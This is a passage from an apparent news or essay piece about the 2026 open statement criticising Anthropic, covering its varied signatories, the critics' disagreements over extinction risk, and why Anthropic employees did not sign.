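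Some of this looks like an argument between people who agree about the danger. Nate Soares and David Krueger, who both signed, fear extinction, and so do many of Anthropic's employees. The two sides disagree about whether a company that shares that fear should be building the technology. If this is now the main dispute, concern has become normal enough that people have moved on to arguing about what it implies.

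A thousand signatures on *The MisAnthropic Statement* show that Anthropic has many critics, but not how many of them are worried about extinction. The statement says only that *Anthropic warns* AI could escape human control. People can sign it without believing the warning, because they can accuse Anthropic of hypocrisy whether or not the warning is true. The signers include Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible; Émile Torres, a prominent critic of the ideas behind AI safety; and Thomas Dietterich, who had criticised the AI Impacts survey for its "AI-doomer" perspective. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, said that the members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything".

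People had been criticising Anthropic from opposite directions for some time. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, has argued that the company always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to the harm its chatbot can do now. The signers also passed over companies with worse records. Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, who run the Future of Life Institute, signed even though the institute had given failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, but not Anthropic, in its index that summer. The organisers said they singled out Anthropic because it alone presents itself as a safety company.

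Disputes about a company's conduct can also stem from disagreement about the risk. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), people's opinion of the company depends on how hard they believe making AI safe is. Anthropic looks good to someone who thinks a careful company with a strong safety culture can solve the problem, but someone who thinks the problem is far beyond any company's present methods won't see being more careful than one's rivals as much of a defence. Two researchers who argue about Anthropic could therefore mainly disagree about whether the chance of disaster is 5% or 90%.

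An Anthropic employee can now say that AI might kill everyone without contradicting her employer, but it would be much harder for her to say that her employer is making this more likely. In July, 533 Anthropic employees had signed the letter that their chief executive also signed. None of the roughly 90 people named on the statement's website gives a current job at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. Many of the Anthropic employees no doubt think the November charges are unfair, and the website doesn't name everyone who signed. But when more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November, the researcher who addressed them, Coxon, had resigned ten weeks earlier.
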